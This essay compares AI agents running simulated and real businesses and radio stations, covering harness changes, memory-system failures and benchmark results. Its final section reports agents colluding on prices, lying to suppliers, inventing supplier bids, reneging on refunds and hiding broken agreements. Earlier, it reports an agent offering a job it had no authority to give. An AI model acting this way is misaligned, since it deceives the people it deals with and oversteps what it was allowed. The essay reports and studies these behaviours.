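Anthropic rebuilt much of Claudius's harness for the second phase of Project Vend. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Several of the new tools took over things that Claudius had previously had to remember or work out:

- A customer database kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders.
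- The inventory always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, so it could see when a price was below cost.
- Claudius could set reminders for itself.
- Payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything.
- A web browser let it check prices and delivery times, although a human still had to approve purchases.

Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. In the first phase, it had tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before quoting. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among the most effective changes and compares procedures to institutional memory. The comparison is apt because a required check comes up at the moment of the decision, so the agent doesn't have to remember that it once quoted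 too low or wrote a note about it.

Claudius's new manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Anthropic wanted Cash to stop the indiscriminate discounts of the first phase, and after it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled under Cash, and with both the shop lost all the revenue from a sale, whereas with a discount it lost only part. Anthropic reports these changes as ratios, so it is unclear whether customers got less from the shop overall. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money despite Cash's management.

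One of Cash's messages shows why a shop should keep its totals in software. Cash told Claudius that revenue was $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The mistake did no obvious harm, but two agents that plan from figures in each other's messages could repeat such an error for weeks, whereas a spreadsheet would recalculate the gap each time.

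The better results can't be attributed to these changes alone, because Anthropic upgraded the model in the same period. It also rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave custom merchandise to a separate agent, Clothius, which sold many of its products at a decent profit. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have helped separate the effects. Some of the tools addressed specific earlier failures, such as selling below cost, so they probably contributed, but nobody knows how much.

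Most of the remaining problems were not caused by poor memory. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. Software could have blocked the job offer by checking permissions, but a better record of past orders would not have prevented either mistake. *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the set-ups from both phases and also found ways to get free goods.

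Andon FM presents the same difficulty. Andon Labs later moved the radio stations from their simple loop to a fuller harness, but it also changed the models. By 13 May 2026, when Andon Labs described the project, DJ Claude was running on Claude Opus 4.7. Without a test of the old model in the new harness, or of the new model in the old harness, any improvement in the broadcasts could be due to either change.

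### Eight months of one memory system

Memory software can also fail, and the agent may then seem forgetful for reasons unrelated to the model. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports on an eight-month coding project with Anthropic's Claude Code that grew to more than 633,000 lines of code. The agent's history was compacted repeatedly. From 2 July, Helwig's software logged every hook. Hooks are small programs that the harness runs at set moments, such as when a session starts or a prompt arrives.

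By 30 August, the log contained 78,933 hook runs and 85 failures, a rate of about 0.1%. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks, and their causes were mundane:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Text encoding on Windows | 20 |
| A search-index fault and database locks | 34 |
| Errors while saving a session's records | 17 |
| Control characters in stored text | 14 |

Helwig fixed most of these, although four of the errors in saving records stopped for no known reason.

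A memory system can have a low failure rate and still not deliver memories to the agent. Helwig's software had a backup model for turning text into the lists of numbers that its search uses. The backup produced lists of 768 numbers, but the index needed 1,024, so the backup could never work and only caused delay. In one case, the software found relevant records but took 8.1 seconds, which exceeded the three-second limit, so the records never reached the prompt. This apparently happened during a ten-day period in which the log shows no failures, because the hook had run to the end. Someone who saw only the agent's reply would have thought the agent had forgotten.

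Helwig describes all 85 failures as "none silent", meaning the software recorded each one as it happened. But a log can't rule out failures that left no entry, and he lists a few ways a failure could go unrecorded, such as a crash before the hook writes its first line.

The project also had a failure that reliable delivery would not have fixed. Early on, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three sessions in a row, although the design documents were in its context each time. This stopped after Helwig required the agent to consult an inventory before proposing anything new and added automatic warnings against rebuilding existing parts. Because he introduced both around the same time, he can't say which one helped. Like the required check in Project Vend, the inventory check comes just before the decision it is meant to influence.

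Automatic warnings can also lose their effect if they appear too often. An early version of one type appeared on about four in five prompts that involved building, investigating or deciding something, and readers learned to skip it. Helwig then restricted the warnings to prompts that shared rare words with a stored record. Over ten days and 68 prompts, the software inserted text three times. He judged all three insertions relevant, but two were on automatic messages that required no decision. The agent's store of past decisions also needed pruning. Only 59 of the 154 decisions that the software extracted from sessions were kept after a review.

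Helwig built the system he is assessing, and the agent that uses it helped run it and draft the paper. The study had no comparison period without the system. He has registered a test that turns the warnings off for 14 days while the software records when they would have appeared, but he has not yet reported a result. His data are therefore good evidence of how memory software breaks, but weak evidence that it makes an agent more coherent.

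### Memories that intrude

Showing an agent more of its memory can also make its actions worse. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories about the user's private life. In one scenario, the task was to merge a large product catalogue, and the irrelevant memory was that the user liked to skim novels. That memory could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

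Across 105 scenarios, memories that suggested impatience, thrift or a similar trait led models to choose worse values for 38% to 83% of the important settings, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These are worst-case rates, because the researchers had refined each scenario over several attempts to maximize the effect. Some of the effect came from wording that the memories shared with the task. When the researchers used memories that shared no words with the task, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

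The effect persisted when three common memory frameworks handled storage and retrieval. The frameworks often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction. Similarly, if an agent running a shop noted that one customer wanted the cheapest option, that note could return weeks later as a rule for choosing suppliers.

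## Are newer models more coherent over long runs?

Operators of the field experiments usually upgraded the model and the harness at about the same time, as Anthropic did in Project Vend, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the harness. The original Vending-Bench comes closest to a fixed test, because Andon Labs kept adding new models to its leaderboard after publishing it in February 2025, apparently under the same rules.

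### Newer models in the original Vending-Bench

The leaderboard shows how far through a run the agent made its last sale, as a percentage. This is a better guide to coherence than profit, because an agent that trades badly until the last day still scores 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful of the original nine models, averaged 82.2%. Among the models that followed in 2025, GPT-5 reached 100%, Grok 4 99.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 94.6%.

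The worst runs improved too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average net worth of about $2,200, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. GPT-5 and Grok 4 finished their worst runs with more than Sonnet's average. The worst run is more informative about breakdowns than the average, in which one very profitable run can hide a failed one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the exception. On average, it stopped selling after 77.8% of the run, slightly earlier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single bad run could explain either model's figure, because a model that sells to the end in four runs and stops almost at once in the fifth averages about 80%. The two models may therefore not really differ.

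The perfect scores are uncertain for the same reason. If none of a model's five runs breaks down, the 95% confidence interval for its true breakdown rate still extends from 0% to about 52%.

### A harder year

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for 365 simulated days. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The research institute Epoch AI says the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, so its scores are not comparable with the original's.

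Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in November 2025, at $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in February 2026, at $8,018. In the results Petersson presented in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's score. The human baseline in the original benchmark, by contrast, came from a person who did the job.

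Petersson also fitted a line to the best Western results, which rose by about $799 a month. Such a line leaves out newer models that do worse than older ones, and Andon Labs found one in May 2026.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high. It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

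Petersson attributes this to a change in how Anthropic trained the model. According to the system card, the company left out a component meant to develop business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. Its absence would explain why Opus 4.8 bargained badly and fell for scams, but it less obviously explains the duplicate notes.

Andon Labs then lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning setting from "Max" to "High". It did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens and gone through more than twice as many compactions, so Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information. Both settings use the same trained model, so the missing training can't explain the difference between them, but it could explain the remaining gap to Opus 4.7.

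Long reasoning may also have cost Opus 4.8 money directly. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, says that the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. If that charge covers reasoning, some of the lower score at Max came from paying for more tokens.

### Why profit is an imperfect measure

Another simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran an online store for a simulated year, five times, starting with ¥100,000. Every model had the same context window limit and room for 20 notes. Fixed rules determined what customers bought and what prices suppliers accepted, so chance had less influence than in Vending-Bench, where a language model writes the suppliers' replies.

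| Model | Average final assets | Purchasing money sent to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs | Repeat-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.4% | 0 of 5 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 | 1.42 |
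| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 | 1.27 |

Opus 4.8 ended the year with nearly twice as much money as Opus 4.7, but again lost more to fraud and negotiated less well. It therefore showed the same weaknesses in both simulations, but they affected profit to different degrees. Luck could also explain part of the gap in profit, since each model had five runs and results varied widely between runs.

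Bankruptcies also make the averages harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 had held the record in Vending-Bench 2, but it went bankrupt here in two of five runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice, both times on day 17, before it had received any revenue. Those two runs show poor cash planning but almost nothing about whether GPT-5.5 can stay coherent for a year. They also lower its average. If they ended with almost no money, its other three runs averaged roughly ¥1.2 million.

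The last column is closer to a test of coherence. For each repeat order, Fan and colleagues measure how far the price exceeds the lowest price the agent has already paid the same supplier for the same item. They divide this excess by what it would be if the agent's own prices had come in random order. A ratio of 1 means no difference from random order, and a lower ratio means the agent built on its earlier bargains. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below 1. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, although it multiplied its money by 14.

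Fan and colleagues give three possible reasons, which their data can't separate. The harness removes old text, including the prices an agent has negotiated. Agents rarely use their notes, which account for 2.1% of all tool calls. And models aren't trained during a run, so they can improve only by reasoning about their own records. Agents also didn't get better at avoiding fraud, since 17 of the 18 models made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers late in the year than early on. Fan and several colleagues have a possible conflict of interest, because they work on the Qwen models at Alibaba and one of those models ranks first for learning.

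One result supports Andon Labs' suspicion about long reasoning. GLM-5.2 finished with ¥301,000 on its high setting and ¥115,000 on its maximum setting. Fan and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

### Agents that stop tending the shop

Profit can also hide an agent's inactivity. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured activity directly. It had eight recent models manage an online shop for 365 simulated days, using real product and demand data from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each model ran three times in ReAct, a minimal harness, and three times in Hermes, which adds planning, memory and code execution.

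The agent can act once every 12 simulated hours, or 60 times in 30 days. Shi and colleagues calculated the share of these opportunities the agent used in every 30-day stretch, and they call the lowest share the Sustained Window Rate. An agent that works steadily for eleven months and does nothing in the twelfth would score close to zero.

| Operator | Final assets, ReAct | Lowest activity, ReAct | Final assets, Hermes | Lowest activity, Hermes |
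|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥40,900 | 99% | ¥52,900 | 66% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ¥20,700 | 11% | ¥59,500 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥31,900 | 45% | ¥35,600 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥25,000 | 11% | ¥24,000 | 18% |

Three people without experience in e-commerce averaged ¥217,600 and never missed an opportunity to act. The best combination of model and harness earned 27% of that. A simple program that checked the shop daily and restocked it using market reports ended with ¥24,500, more than 6 of the 16 combinations did.

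Low activity does not always mean failure. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any agent in Hermes, although in its quietest month it used only about one opportunity in five. An agent with a well-chosen range of products may have less to do. But Shi and colleagues also read the agents' records and found familiar problems in them:

- Abandonment. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, although it still had workable options.
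- Temporal error. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered that the run would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days to go, and corrected itself only when the supposed last day had passed.
- A false belief in memory. Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. In the simulation, each product had its own demand. The agent kept acting on its theory, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

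In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also believed that its business was about to end, and it wrote closure notices. Qwen3.7-Max made a similar mistake but only stopped filling empty places. It noticed the mistake once the supposed last day had passed, so the error probably affected only a few days. MerchantBench did not test older models, so it shows that these failures persist but not whether they have become rarer.

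### The AI Village in early and late 2025

Older and newer models worked on the same goals in the AI Village. Its organisers report that agents from early 2025 often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours, while later ones stayed on task for longer. o3 regularly left its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, which the organisers had not seen GPT-5.2 do. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was only misclicking, and the organisers had to step in with what they called an AI mental health intervention. Gemini 3 Pro continued after setbacks without expressing distress.

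The circumstances had also changed, since the organisers had closed the chat to visitors, extended the working day and set different goals. Two projects in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 took part together allow a fairer comparison. Opus played 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Sonnet played 8 matches and built 8 exhibits. These counts measure speed and reliability more than how well the models remember commitments, and Sonnet had been accumulating notes for far longer.

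Improvement was also uneven. GPT-5 neglected its goals for weeks while it worked on spreadsheets, as o3 had. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving every email at once. The organisers found that even the later agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks, which resembles the falling activity in MerchantBench.

A model may also look more coherent when it is new to the Village. Opus 4.5 had only recently joined when it outpaced Sonnet, but by August 2026 it did not recognise messages it had sent. Comparing a new agent with an old one therefore can't separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a shorter history.

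### New models with old histories

Andon Labs carried out several model swaps at its radio stations, and they work as natural experiments.

When Grok 4.20 took over as DJ Grok, the DJ's history was full of catchphrases, and the new model kept using them. DJ Gemini's history was at least as repetitive, since nearly every commentary followed one template. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the template for about a day and then began to speak differently.

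Self-conditioning can account for both results if the two models differ in how strongly they copy. Suppose a new model uses a template only 70% as often as the template appears in its context window. Each time new commentary replaces the contents of the window, the template's share falls by 30%, so after five replacements it is at 17% of its original level (0.7^5). If a model copies at the full rate, the share stays the same. Small differences between models could therefore determine whether an inherited habit fades within a day or lasts for months.

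According to Andon Labs, Grok 4.3, the next model on DJ Grok's station, almost stopped speaking. But listeners later heard it introduce the same jazz track for hours. Earlier models had filled the history with talk, so the silence probably came from the new model or the harness.

On the Claude station, Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku 4.5, which had turned activist and tried to quit. Opus is a much larger Anthropic model than Haiku, so the swap changed size as well as generation. By late June, Opus 4.8 was running the station, which had about 60% of Andon FM's listeners. Petersson says it is hard to tell why they preferred it. The station also accepted a $250 advertising offer, but it tended to spend money as soon as it received any, partly on new songs.

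The swaps show that a newer model can pick up an older model's habits, and can also drop them without anyone clearing the history. They don't show how much of a station's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the history, because each swap happened only once and Andon Labs also rebuilt the harness. Andon Labs' replays of the request for a Nazi song show that the model affected that decision. They are better controlled than the swaps because every model started from the same history.

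Changing conditions can make comparisons between models misleading, as at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. The café lost about $6,000 over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting fixed costs, and did somewhat better after GPT-5.5 took over. But only Gemini had to handle the unusual demand that came with newspaper coverage of the opening.

### Fewer breakdowns, more broken agreements

The published accounts of 2026 models in these simulations contain nothing like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI. This is weak evidence that such episodes have disappeared, because nobody has counted them in either generation. But Andon Labs readily publishes strange behaviour and would probably have mentioned them if they were still common.

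Some of the newer mistakes involve faulty reasoning from accurate records. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it found no past sales outside those hours and concluded that the hours were ideal, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

Agents have also begun to break rules competently. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 told a customer that it would refund her $3.50. It remembered the promise but repeatedly reversed its decision on whether to pay, reasoning that "every dollar counts". In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines and can email each other, agents have colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about rival offers.

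Such behaviour hasn't increased with every new model. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, only price-fixing, and less of it than before. Opus 4.8 was the model trained without the business component, so both its profits and its misconduct fell in Vending-Bench. The later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

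A model can also do well without such methods. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Arena with clean tactics. The article's source is a post by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later won an Arena contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with an average balance of $11,182. That balance doesn't count as a new high for Vending-Bench 2, because competing agents face different conditions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

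Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It did not tell Kimi K3 for a week that it had broken one of their agreements. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings may be compatible, since they come from different tests. A model that knows it is in a simulated contest may treat bluffing as part of the game.

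A broken agreement doesn't by itself show whether the agent forgot it or chose to ignore it. Claudius may well have forgotten its decision to end discounts, but Opus 5's week of silence suggests that it knew what it had agreed to, so a better memory would not have made it keep the agreement.
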